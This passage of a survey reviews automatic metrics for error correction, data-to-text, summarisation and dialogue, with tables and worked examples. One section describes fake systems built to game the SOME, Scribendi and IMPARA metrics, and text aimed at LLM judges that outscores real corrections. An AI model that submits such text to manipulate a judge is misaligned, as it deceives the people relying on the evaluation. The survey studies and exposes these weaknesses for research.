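Kobayashi and colleagues used the comparisons to rank the systems with TrueSkill, an algorithm devised for rating players of games. It treats each comparison as a match and updates both systems' ratings according to the result. The fluent human corrections came first and GPT-3.5 second, both well ahead of the minimal human corrections. Because the top two texts differ so much from the rest, the benchmark has one setting with 12 texts that excludes them and another with 14 that includes them. Both settings leave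 out the uncorrected text. People ranked it last, and most metrics also score it so low that including it inflates almost every correlation.

### Agreement on systems and on sentences

The figures below come from Kobayashi and colleagues' study of LLM judges and use the sentence-based judgements. ERRANT is a successor to M2 that relies more on grammar to extract edits. The judge is a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

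| Metric | References | System-level Pearson, 12 texts | System-level Pearson, 14 texts | Sentence-level accuracy, 12 texts | Sentence-level Kendall, 12 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | yes | 0.658 | −0.336 | 0.512 | 0.200 |
| ERRANT | yes | 0.557 | −0.587 | 0.498 | 0.189 |
| GLEU | yes | 0.847 | −0.039 | 0.673 | 0.351 |
| Scribendi | none | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.354 | −0.238 |
| SOME | none | 0.892 | 0.931 | 0.768 | 0.555 |
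| IMPARA | none | 0.911 | 0.932 | 0.761 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4 on edits | none | 0.839 | 0.786 | 0.698 | 0.395 |
| GPT-4 on sentences | none | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.784 | 0.567 |
| GPT-4 on sentences, fluency prompt | none | 0.913 | 0.952 | 0.819 | 0.637 |

The reference-based metrics agree far less with human rankings when the two fluent texts are included, because people liked these texts best but they contain many changes that appear in no reference. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun in which ERRANT ranked them 14th and 12th out of 14. SOME ranked them first and second, as people did.

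Agreement on single sentences is much weaker. SOME ranks the wrong correction higher in nearly one comparison out of four, compared with one in two for a coin toss. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the annotators often disagreed with each other. Scribendi has only three possible scores, so many comparisons end in a tie, which makes its accuracy of 0.354 look worse than chance. Ryu and colleagues report 0.740 for the same metric on the same judgements, presumably because they handle ties differently.

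The system-level correlations cannot show which of the leading metrics is best. With 12 texts, the standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.67 to 0.97. Kobayashi and colleagues also computed correlations for groups of only four systems adjacent in the human ranking, and for most metrics these varied between positive and negative values. SOME was the most stable of the trained metrics. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that correlations over a dozen systems have saturated, and recommend sentence-level comparisons to tell good metrics apart.

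How well LLM judges perform depends heavily on the model and prompt. When GPT-3.5 judged edits, its system-level correlation was −0.270 on the 12 texts. Ryu and colleagues tried GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, with their own prompt. When judging sentences, it reached an accuracy of 0.736, not far below SOME's, but its system-level correlation was 0.080.

Part of the gap between metrics and people came from how researchers combined the scores. They ranked systems by counting wins when people were the judges, but by averaging scores when they used metrics. Suppose system A gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three sentences and system B gets 0.7 on each. B has the higher average (0.70 against 0.57), but A wins two of the three comparisons. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) applied TrueSkill to the metrics' scores as well. On the 14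 texts, IMPARA's correlation with the sentence-based human ranking rose from 0.887 to 0.975 and SOME's from 0.931 to 0.971, but GLEU's fell from 0.155 to 0.017. TrueSkill also requires the outputs of every system in the comparison, so researchers can no longer just quote a score from an earlier paper.

References remain useful when corrections stay close to the source. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) represents each edit by the change it makes to the sentence's numerical representation, and gives partial credit when a system's edit resembles one in the reference. On the 12 texts with edit-based judgements, this metric's Spearman correlation was 0.979, against 0.944 for SOME. When the fluent texts were included, its Pearson correlation was at most 0.705, against 0.965 for SOME.

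The advantage of reference-free scoring also shrinks outside learner essays. GREEN, a reference-based metric that counts word sequences, had a Spearman correlation of 0.786 on eight versions of Wikipedia text written by native speakers, compared with 0.619 for IMPARA and 0.548 for SOME. Eight versions are too few to rank the three metrics firmly.

### JELV, SURE and RM-EVAL

Three newer metrics learn from judgements about which edits or corrections are good. The oldest, *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025), still starts from references but is designed to recognise valid edits that match none of them. *JELV* defines an edit as valid if the result is grammatical, keeps the intended meaning and reads more fluently than before.

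To test a judge of edit validity, Zhan and colleagues assembled 2,797 pairs of sentences that differ in a single edit. In 1,459 pairs, the edit is valid. Experts checked most of the pairs, but 835 of the valid ones came from an existing set of references and were not rechecked. A chain of three language models, each revising the previous model's output, matched these labels 91% of the time. The researchers then trained a small classifier to reproduce the chain's output. It is correct on 85% of the edits it labels valid and 79% of edits overall.

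Their metric first matches a system's edits against the references. The classifier gets the edits that fail to match, and the ones it accepts count as correct. The resulting edit score goes into a mixture much like the one from 2016:

final score = (1 − γ) · edit score + γ · fluency

Fluency is 1/(1 + log perplexity), with perplexity again computed by GPT-2. Zhan and colleagues chose the weight γ on the half of SEEDA about genetic testing and tested the metric on the half about social media, then swapped the halves. This is sounder than choosing the weight on the test data, as the 2016 study did. On the social media half, the metric's system-level Pearson correlation was 0.932 without the fluent texts and 0.947 with them, while M2's fell from 0.654 to −0.293.

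The edit score contributed nothing to the second of those results, the Pearson correlation with the fluent texts included. The best γ was 1.00 in both halves, which removes the edit score and leaves only GPT-2's fluency score for the output. An irrelevant but fluent sentence would therefore score very well.

The two metrics from September 2026 are reward models, which learn to give the better of two texts a higher score. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained theirs, RM-EVAL, on SEEDA's human comparisons. If R is the model's score, training minimises

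loss = −log σ(R(S, better) − R(S, worse))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the better correction scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

SURE, by Ryu and colleagues, uses the same kind of loss with two additions. One trains the model to score grammaticality, faithfulness and fluency separately, and the other trains it to identify which of the learner's errors the correction has resolved. Three LLM judges provided the training labels by comparing the two corrections in each of 8,093 pairs. All three agreed on 60% of the pairs, and Ryu and colleagues trained on 2,400 of those. Many of these pairs consist of a minimal correction and a freer rewrite.

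Each study compares its metric with the same older ones. These are the accuracies on sentence-based judgements with the fluent texts included:

| New metric | Its accuracy | ERRANT in the same study | SOME in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| JELV (social media half) | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.405 |
| SURE | 0.808 | 0.517 | 0.769 |
| RM-EVAL | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

All three beat ERRANT by a wide margin. When the fluent texts were included, SURE's system-level Pearson correlation was 0.970, compared with −0.656 for ERRANT and 0.542 for GLEU.

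The comparison with SOME in the JELV study cannot be right as it stands. Zhan and colleagues report accuracies for SOME of 0.405 and 0.403 on the two halves of the benchmark, while the other two studies give about 0.76 for the whole. Accuracy on the whole must lie between the accuracies on the two halves, so the studies must have calculated accuracy differently. When Ryu and colleagues reran JELV on the full benchmark, its accuracy was 0.722, below SOME's 0.769 but far above ERRANT's.

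Unlike the competing metrics, RM-EVAL was trained on human comparisons from SEEDA, the same dataset used to test it. Wu and colleagues split the comparisons into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. But SEEDA has only 391 different source sentences, so unless the split kept all comparisons of a sentence together, the model was tested on sentences it had already seen in training, corrected by the same systems. The advantage this gives can vanish on unfamiliar text, as it did for the trained metric of 2019, so RM-EVAL's score of 0.84 needs to be checked on different data. GPT-5, prompted as a judge without any such training, reached 0.83.

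SURE was not trained on SEEDA's sentences, which makes its score of 0.808 more convincing. But on Wikipedia text, it ranked systems less accurately than SOME and IMPARA did.

Wu and colleagues also used RM-EVAL to steer a correction system as it generated text. At each step, the system chose the continuation with the best combination of its own probability and RM-EVAL's score. The average reward rose from 3.02 to 3.53, and GPT-5 preferred the steered output to the ordinary output in 64% of comparisons. No people rated the results. This kind of steering optimizes for a metric, so it raises quality only as long as the metric gives its highest scores to good corrections.

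### Nonsense that scores higher than real corrections

In their *Reliability Crisis* paper, Goto and colleagues looked for the outputs that scored highest, whether or not they were corrections. They built four false systems, one each to target SOME, Scribendi, IMPARA and the LLM judges. They compared these with ten real systems, including some of the strongest of 2024, on 4,384 sentences by learners and native speakers.

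The false system for SOME answered every sentence with "The weather is mild." For the learner who wrote "You will be interesting in this job?", SOME's three models gave this answer 1.031 for grammaticality, 1.012 for fluency and 0.431 for meaning preservation. The total is

0.55 × 1.031 + 0.43 × 1.012 + 0.02 × 0.431 = 0.567 + 0.435 + 0.009 ≈ 1.01

The model for M correctly gave a low score, 0.431, but M's weight of 0.02 was too small to matter. Even with an M of zero, the total would have been 1.00, while the best real system averaged 0.846. If real corrections earned a perfect 1 for meaning, and the other two weights shrank in proportion as M's grew, M would need a weight of about 0.24, twelve times the actual one, for the best real system to tie.

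The false system for Scribendi changed one word, giving "What will be interesting in this job?" The learner's mistake is still there and the question now means something else. But the perplexity fell from 225.19 to 221.81 and the surface similarity was 0.894, so the output met both conditions and scored 1. The similarity ratio measures spelling, and changing one word in seven hardly affects it. The perplexity condition treats any decrease, even one of 1.5%, the same as a full correction. Over the whole test set, this system scored 4,179 out of a possible 4,384, while the best real system scored 2,200.

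For IMPARA, the false output was "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." The sentence is fluent and, like the learner's, mentions a job. Its similarity to the learner's sentence was 0.902, just over the filter's threshold, so its score depended only on Q, which is computed without the learner's sentence. Q was 0.935. The false system averaged 0.911, against 0.763 for the best real one. The filter did reject "The weather is mild.", which got zero from IMPARA every time, so it can detect a change of subject, but it cannot detect a change of meaning within the same subject.

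LLM judges were vulnerable as well. With most of the models tested, a fake system could outscore real ones by submitting text aimed at the judge in place of a correction.

Goto and colleagues repeated the test with the 14 texts from SEEDA and got similar results. SOME scored the fluent human corrections, which people had ranked first, at 0.846 and "The weather is mild." at 1.013.

### Averaging ranks over several metrics

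Each false system was built to exploit one metric, so the others might catch it. Goto and colleagues therefore ranked all 14 systems by each metric and averaged the ranks. In what they call the absolute setting, which uses average or total scores from SOME, IMPARA and Scribendi, the ranks work out as follows:

| System | SOME | IMPARA | Scribendi | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, the best real system | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
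| False system for IMPARA | 2 | 1 | 12 | 5.00 |
| False system for Scribendi | 13 | 12 | 1 | 8.67 |
| False system for SOME | 1 | 13 | 13 | 9.00 |
| EditScorer, a weak real system | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10.67 |
| False system for LLM judges | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13.33 |

No false system ranks first any more, but the false system for IMPARA ranks fifth of 14, ahead of six real systems. SOME also gave its fluent, on-topic sentences high scores, so two of the three metrics overrated it and overrode the third. "The weather is mild." still ranks ahead of two real systems.

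In the relative setting, which ranks systems using TrueSkill and nine metrics, the false systems for SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA drop below all the real ones. The false system for the LLM judges comes sixth, ahead of five real systems. Six of the nine metrics were LLM judges (three models in each of two formats), so they shared the weakness it exploited. Averaging metrics helps only to the extent that they fail in different ways.

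A stricter rule would use each system's worst rank. In the absolute setting, the four false systems would then rank 12, 13, 13 and 14, and every real system would rank ahead of them except EditScorer, which would tie the best of them at 12. But this rule lets a single metric give a real system a poor rank, and metrics often disagree about real systems. Labib and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was trained on learner corrections, its Scribendi score fell from 0.684 to 0.519, while its ERRANT score rose from 0.459 to 0.660. Goto and colleagues also did not try to build a system that exploits all the metrics at once, though they say one may be possible.

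### Why the correlations gave no warning

SEEDA has the same limitation as the set of 2014 systems because it, too, contains only genuine attempts at correction. If every system gets about the same score for meaning, the M term adds about the same amount to every total, and the ranking is the same whether M's weight is 0.02 or 0.24. A high correlation is then no evidence that the weight is large enough.

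The human ratings may even have lowered the weight on meaning. Yoshimura and colleagues chose SOME's weights for their agreement with human ratings of sentences. On SEEDA, Ryu and colleagues found a strong negative correlation across systems between SOME's meaning and fluency scores. A system that rewrites awkward phrases gets a lower meaning score than one that leaves them alone, even if the rewriting is good. People preferred the rewriting, so a larger weight on meaning would probably have lowered SOME's correlation with their ratings.

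The training data for SURE have a similar bias. In 1,136 of the 2,400 pairs, the LLM judges' overall preference was for the correction they considered less faithful to the source. They preferred the one they considered less grammatical in only 33 pairs. The overall score is therefore unlikely to depend much on faithfulness. SURE also scores faithfulness separately, but on another set of human ratings, that score was higher for the more faithful correction only 54% of the time. The figure for SOME's M was 84%, though M was trained on ratings from the same dataset.

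Including one nonsense system in the benchmark would have exposed the problem. SOME's Spearman correlation with the sentence-based human ranking of the 14 texts is 0.916. If "The weather is mild." were added as a 15th text, and people ranked it last while SOME ranked it first, the correlation would fall to 0.56.

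## Rating sentences generated from structured data

In grammatical error correction, the source is already a sentence, and a system can do fairly well by copying most of it. In data-to-text generation, the source is a record, such as a row in a database, and the system has to write the whole sentence itself. One record for a restaurant in San Francisco contains three facts:

| Name | Area | Price range |
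|---|---|---|
| la ciccia | bernal heights | moderate |

A system turned this record into "la ciccia, is in the bernal heights area with a moderate price range." Apart from the stray comma, this is a good sentence, and crowd workers gave it a median rating of 5.5 out of 6. Suppose the system had instead written "la ciccia is in the bernal heights area." Without the comma, the English is better, but someone choosing a restaurant would not learn the price range. A metric that takes only the output would not detect that the price range is missing.

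The human reference for one restaurant record is "la ciccia is a moderate price restaurant in bernal heights". The system's output for that record is worded differently, and BLEU gave it a score of zero. Checking the output against the record instead of the reference avoids this problem.

### A network that takes the record and the sentence

Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2017), in *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, trained a neural network to predict the human rating from the record and the sentence. It works in three steps:

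1. A program converts the record into a sequence of tokens. In both record and sentence, it replaces most values with placeholders such as "X-food", so that the network does not have to learn every name. It leaves a value in the sentence alone if that value does not match the record.
2. Two recurrent networks, one for the record and one for the sentence, process the tokens one at a time. At each step, a network combines the new token with a list of numbers that carries information from the earlier ones. The list after the last token represents the whole sequence.
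3. Further layers combine the two lists into a single number, rounded to the nearest half point between 1 and 6.

Training minimises the squared difference between the network's predicted rating and the human rating. The network has to learn from examples that omitting a price given in the record goes with a low rating, because nothing in its design makes it check the record's price against the sentence.

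The training dataset was small, with 2,460 rated outputs from three systems, LOLS, RNNLG and TGen. The outputs described restaurants (404 from the BAGEL dataset and 1,181 from SFRest) and hotels (875 from SFHot). At least three crowd workers rated the overall quality of each output, and the network had to predict the median rating. The workers agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.45.

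### Damaging good sentences to get more examples

To get more training data, Dušek and colleagues damaged sentences automatically. Their program removed a word, repeated a word in place, repeated it somewhere else, inserted a random word, or replaced a word with a random one. Their 2019 follow-up gives an example for a restaurant called House of Nanking:

| Errors added | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | house of nanking serves chinese food. |
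| 1 | house of nanking restaurant chinese food. |
| 2 | house of nanking serves food chinese food cheaply. |
| 3 | food house of nanking house of nanking serves chinese chinese food. |

Each error lowers the rating by one point, except that the first error lowers a rating of 5.5 or 6 to 4. The researchers also added errors to human references, assuming the originals would deserve a 6.

Most of this damage makes the English unnatural, so the network can learn to give many of the damaged sentences low ratings without using the record. For example, deleting "moderate" from the la ciccia sentence leaves "with a price range", which is odd whatever the record contains. Deleting "chinese" from the original sentence, however, would leave a fluent sentence that omits a fact.

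Dušek and colleagues tested six versions of the network, S1 to S6, each trained on more data than the one before. They used cross-validation, training on three fifths of the ratings, tuning on one fifth and testing on the remaining fifth. For comparison, they scored the same outputs with BLEU and three other metrics that measure overlap with references. A constant baseline gives every sentence the average human rating, 4.5.

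| Metric | Training examples | Pearson | Spearman | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | none | – | – | 1.013 |
| BLEU | none | 0.074 | 0.061 | 2.264 |
| METEOR | none | 0.095 | 0.099 | 1.820 |
| ROUGE-L | none | 0.079 | 0.072 | 1.312 |
| CIDEr | none | 0.061 | 0.058 | 2.606 |
| S1: human ratings only | 1,476 | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.948 |
| S2: plus damaged outputs | 3,937 | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.948 |
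| S3: plus references for the training records | 13,442 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.930 |
| S4: plus references the generation systems had trained on | 45,137 | 0.330 | 0.274 | 0.914 |
| S5: plus references for the test records | 57,372 | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.937 |
| S6: plus the remaining references | 80,522 | 0.354 | 0.287 | 0.909 |

S5 and S6 are not strictly reference-free, because their training data include references for the test records. S4 is the best of the others. Its Pearson correlation is 21% higher than S1's, which used no artificial data, but its Spearman correlation is only 5% higher.

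All six versions correlate with the ratings much better than BLEU does, but BLEU is a weak baseline for single sentences. Always predicting 4.5 is harder to beat. Its average error is 1.01 points, compared with 0.91 for S4. On root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, S4 is only slightly better than this constant baseline (1.226 against 1.233), and S1 is worse.

Some of the remaining error comes from the ratings. For a hotel record with a name and a price range, one system wrote "the intercontinental san francisco is in the pricey price range." The sentence contains both facts, and its only flaw is the clumsy "pricey price". Yet the median human rating was 2, while S4 predicted 5.

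### Hotels and systems missing from the training data

A developer would want to use such a metric on a new domain or a new system. Dušek and colleagues tested both cases, with hotels as the new domain and LOLS as the new system. They trained each version of the network in three ways: on 200 ratings from the new domain or system, on ratings from everything else, and on both together. Of the 200 ratings, they used 100 for training and 100 for deciding which state of the network to keep. These are the Pearson correlations:

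| Version | Hotels: 200 hotel ratings | Hotels: no hotel ratings | Hotels: both | LOLS: 200 LOLS ratings | LOLS: no LOLS ratings | LOLS: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.147 | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.341 | 0.097 | 0.174 |
| S2 | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.358 | 0.115 | 0.203 |
| S3 | 0.176 | 0.147 | 0.219 | 0.378 | 0.112 | 0.404 |
| S4 | 0.264 | 0.162 | 0.247 | 0.390 | 0.247 | 0.370 |
| S5 | 0.280 | 0.173 | 0.210 | 0.398 | 0.229 | 0.386 |
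| S6 | 0.271 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.390 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

When the network was trained without hotel ratings, its correlation on hotels never reached 0.2, although hotel and restaurant records have much the same structure. The word-overlap metrics did worse, with METEOR highest at 0.076. But no version of the network, however it was trained, had a lower root mean squared error on hotels than the constant baseline. Learned metrics for translation also tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

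For LOLS, artificial data partly compensated for the missing ratings. Without LOLS ratings, the correlation rose from 0.097 in S1, below METEOR's 0.141, to 0.247 in S4. This makes sense because the network learns about the domain from damaged references, whichever system wrote the outputs.

Dušek and colleagues conclude that very small amounts of data from the new domain or system help noticeably. For LOLS, 200 ratings were enough by themselves to raise S1 from 0.097 to 0.341. The same number of hotel ratings was not enough, since S1 scored 0.147 with them and 0.162 with about 1,600 restaurant ratings. The hotel score rose to 0.264 only in S4, which presumably also had many damaged hotel references. Someone moving to a new domain would therefore need a few hundred ratings and many human-written sentences.

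Once the 200 ratings were available, the other data seldom helped and sometimes made results worse. Adding ratings of the other two systems' outputs lowered S1's correlation on LOLS from 0.341 to 0.174.

### Learning to rate and rank together

The rule that each error costs one point is arbitrary. It is much safer to assume that a sentence with one added error is better than the same sentence with three. Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, used this by training one network on two kinds of example. For a single rated sentence, the loss is the squared error, as before. For a pair, the network scores both sentences and the loss is

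max(0, 1 − (score of the better sentence − score of the worse one))

If the less damaged sentence gets 4.5 and the more damaged one 4.2, the loss is 0.7. The loss falls to zero once the less damaged sentence scores a full point higher.

The Pearson correlation on the 2017 ratings rose from 0.330 to 0.369, an increase of 12%. Ranking accounts for about two thirds of the gain, since the new network reached 0.343 without the pairs. The new network also had more damaged sentences to train on, because a bug in the 2017 code had left out some of the systems' outputs. The average error rose slightly to 0.925 points, probably because pairs contain no information about the exact rating.

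Dušek and colleagues also tested ranking on outputs from 21 systems in the E2E challenge, a contest to generate restaurant descriptions. Given two outputs for the same record, the network picked the one people preferred 70.8% of the time when trained without artificial pairs and 74.0% with them. The test records were new, but the training data included outputs from the same systems, so these results do not show how well the network would rank outputs from an unfamiliar system. Training on the 2017 ratings and the E2E rankings together did not improve performance, even though both datasets include restaurants.

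### Measuring fluency with a language model

If much of what the network learns is fluency, a language model can measure fluency without human ratings. But rare words distort the score, as with Scribendi's perplexity. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) illustrates this with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but the second is less probable because Tuvalu is rarer in most training text.

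Their metric, SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio), corrects for this:

SLOR(S) = (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)) / |S|

Here p_M(S) is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence, and |S| is its length in tokens. The unigram probability p_u(S) is the product of the words' overall frequencies. SLOR therefore measures how much more probable the words are in this order than they would be as a random collection.

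With invented probabilities, and counting only the six words, the calculation looks like this:

| Sentence | p_M | p_u | ln p_M / 6 | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a citizen of France | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁶ | −3.45 | 2.69 |
| He is a citizen of Tuvalu | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁹ | −4.61 | 2.69 |
| He is citizen a of France | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | −4.99 | 1.15 |

For the first sentence, SLOR is (−20.72 + 36.84) / 6 = 2.69. Tuvalu is a thousand times rarer than France in both columns, so the difference cancels out. Scrambling the words lowers p_M but leaves p_u unchanged, so SLOR falls.

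Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on sentence shortening, a different task from data-to-text generation. People had rated the fluency of 2,955 sentences shortened by four systems on a scale from 1 to 3. SLOR's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.403 for the log-probability per word without the frequency correction. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference, reached 0.429 when given three to five references per sentence and 0.406 when given one.

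The advantage depended on the system. For two of the four, ROUGE-L was better (0.471 against 0.363, and 0.392 against 0.340). For another, ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.013, while SLOR's was 0.257. Although the language model was trained on news, SLOR's correlation was higher on letters, journals and non-fiction (0.452 to 0.484) than on news (0.403). References still contained extra information, since adding normalised ROUGE-L to a version of SLOR gave a correlation of 0.496.

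SLOR does not use the record, however, so it would miss the dropped price.

### Checking each fact in the record

Language models that check the facts one by one have since replaced the recurrent networks. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned open models to label every fact in the record as correct, incorrect or omitted in the text, and to list extra facts that appear only in the text. The labels give two scores:

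- precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)
- recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

If the facts to check for la ciccia are its area and price range, the sentence without the price gets one fact right and omits the other. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, and the label identifies the missing fact.

The training data are still artificial, but Efimov-Zhang and colleagues mostly alter the record rather than the text. To simulate an omission, they add a fact to the record that the text does not mention. The text stays fluent, so the model cannot find the error just by recognising bad English, as it often could with the 2017 data.

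The best fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, had a combined score with a Spearman correlation of 0.896 with human judgements of descriptions of encyclopaedia facts. The correlation was 0.785 for GPT-5.1, prompted to apply the same labels, and 0.733 for an older method based on textual inference. The choice of model makes a large difference, though, and a 14-billion-parameter version reached only 0.695. On restaurant descriptions from the E2E dataset, the older inference method, which uses hand-written templates, was slightly better at detecting missing information than any fine-tuned model.

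Models now transfer much better to a new domain. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on encyclopaedia facts and others on restaurant data as well, then tested them all on restaurant data. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, leaving out the restaurant data in training changed the scores for detecting error-free texts and missing information by at most 0.6 points out of 100. The models were worse at naming extra facts in exactly the expected form.

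Newer metrics still agree only weakly with people on the 2017 datasets. *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports Spearman correlations with overall quality of 0.190 to 0.280 for a judge based on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 0.256 to 0.346 for its own metric. The 2017 network had a correlation of 0.274 over all three datasets, but it had the advantage of training on ratings from them. Noisy ratings probably limit all of these correlations.

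Developers also use LLM judges that mark errors in the text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest models agreed with crowd workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. Marking 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, and about $500 with crowd workers. But an omission leaves nothing in the text to mark, and Kasner and colleagues recommend combining this method with others. In *OpeNLGauge*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) avoid this problem by letting the judge report an error without a location. The judging guidelines in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) do not count omissions as errors, so the sentence that leaves out la ciccia's price would pass.

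## Shortcuts in metrics for summaries and dialogue

A good description of a restaurant record states all three of its facts, but a news article holds far more facts, and a good summary leaves most of them out. A metric that scores a summary against its article therefore has to check both consistency and relevance. Consistency, or faithfulness, is whether the article supports everything in the summary. Relevance is whether the summary contains the article's important points.

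### Comparing answers to the same questions

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) checks both qualities with two models, one that writes questions and one that answers them. Suppose an article reads "The council closed Harbour Bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks. Repairs will take six weeks," and its summary reads "The council closed the bridge on Tuesday."

To check consistency, QuestEval picks out the nouns and names in the summary and generates a question to which each one is the answer. It then answers the same questions from the article and measures how many words the two answers share, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

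| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the article | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who closed the bridge? | council | council | 1 |
| What did the council close? | bridge | Harbour Bridge | 0.67 |
| When did the council close the bridge? | Tuesday | Monday | 0 |

The average, 0.56, is the summary's precision. For relevance, the questions come from the article, and each has a weight for its importance:

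recall = Σ (weight × probability that the summary contains an answer) / Σ weight

Suppose the question of what the council closed has a weight of 0.9, what the engineers found 0.8, and how long repairs will take 0.3. The summary answers only the first, so recall is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.50.

Recall gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose this because word overlap would give "ACL" no credit where the article has "Association for Computational Linguistics". As a result, a summary that gives the wrong day still counts as covering the day, and only precision penalises the error. The weights come from a model that has learned which questions existing human summaries answer, so QuestEval uses references in training but not in scoring.

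Scialom and colleagues tested the metric on news summaries that were written by 16 systems and rated by three experts. The results are Pearson correlations for individual summaries. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in a summary with those of the words in the reference.

| Metric | References | Consistency | Relevance | Average of four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 11 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.231 |
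| BERTScore | 1 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.118 |
| QuestEval, precision only | none | 0.465 | 0.222 | 0.284 |
| QuestEval, recall only | none | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.275 |
| QuestEval | none | 0.420 | 0.392 | 0.335 |

Most large summarisation datasets have one reference per article, so BERTScore's 0.118 is the realistic comparison.

### Testing whether the document entails the summary

Another approach uses a model trained for natural language inference, which estimates the probability that one text entails another. Early attempts gave the model the entire document and worked badly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example in which the third sentence of a summary has no support in the article, yet the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Such models learn from pairs of single sentences, so Laban and colleagues split both texts and scored every pair:

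| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of their metric, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest value in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them to get 0.67. The other version, SummaC-Conv, applies learned weights to all the values in each column. It separated consistent from inconsistent summaries with a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

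With averaging, a summariser can raise its score without removing the unsupported sentence. If it added a sentence copied word for word from the article, that sentence's entailment score would be close to 1 and the average would rise to about 0.75.

### Why dialogue has no usable reference

A good reply in a conversation may look nothing like the reference. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a system's reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Both are good replies, but they have opposite meanings and no words in common, so the system's reply gets a BLEU score of 0. More references would hardly help, since nobody can list every reasonable reply. On Twitter conversations, the best of nine reference-based metrics had a Spearman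 correlation of 0.36 with human ratings. On technical support chats, none correlated significantly with human ratings, although two groups of human judges agreed with each other at about 0.95 on both datasets. Developers of dialogue metrics therefore turned to scoring the reply against the conversation so far.

### A surface property that tracks quality

A metric can correlate highly with human ratings even if it measures the wrong thing. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) formally describes how this happens. For a source x and an output y, let F(x, y) be the metric's score, H(x, y) the human score, and S(x, y) a surface property such as length. Researchers test the metric on data from a distribution p_eval. A second, carefully constructed distribution is called p_test.

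S is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H under p_eval but not under p_test. The metric F is spuriously correlated with S if two conditions hold:

1. F and H correlate strongly under p_eval but not under p_test.
2. F still correlates with S under p_test.

For example, if a test set contains only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will predict human ratings of reply quality very well. It will fail if the bad replies are grammatical but irrelevant. SOME, the metric for grammatical error correction, failed in the same way on "The weather is mild."

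Here is an invented example with eight summarisation systems. The metric is simply the percentage of words that a system copies from the article.

| System | Human rating of faithfulness, 1 to 5 | Metric: words copied, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 62 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 66 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 60 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 64 |

Over all eight systems, the Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the metric ranks 25 of the 28 pairs correctly. Systems 1 to 4 tend to invent things when they rephrase the article, so the ones that copy more are more faithful. Systems 5 to 8 can rephrase without inventing, and the small differences in how much they copy are unrelated to faithfulness. Among these four, the correlation is exactly 0 and the metric ranks three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than chance, so it can't help a developer choose between two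 good systems.

A metric can lose accuracy among strong systems without using a shortcut, because strong systems are close in quality and any imperfect metric ranks close systems less reliably. The second condition is needed to distinguish a metric that tracks copying from one that is only noisy.

### Copied text in summaries

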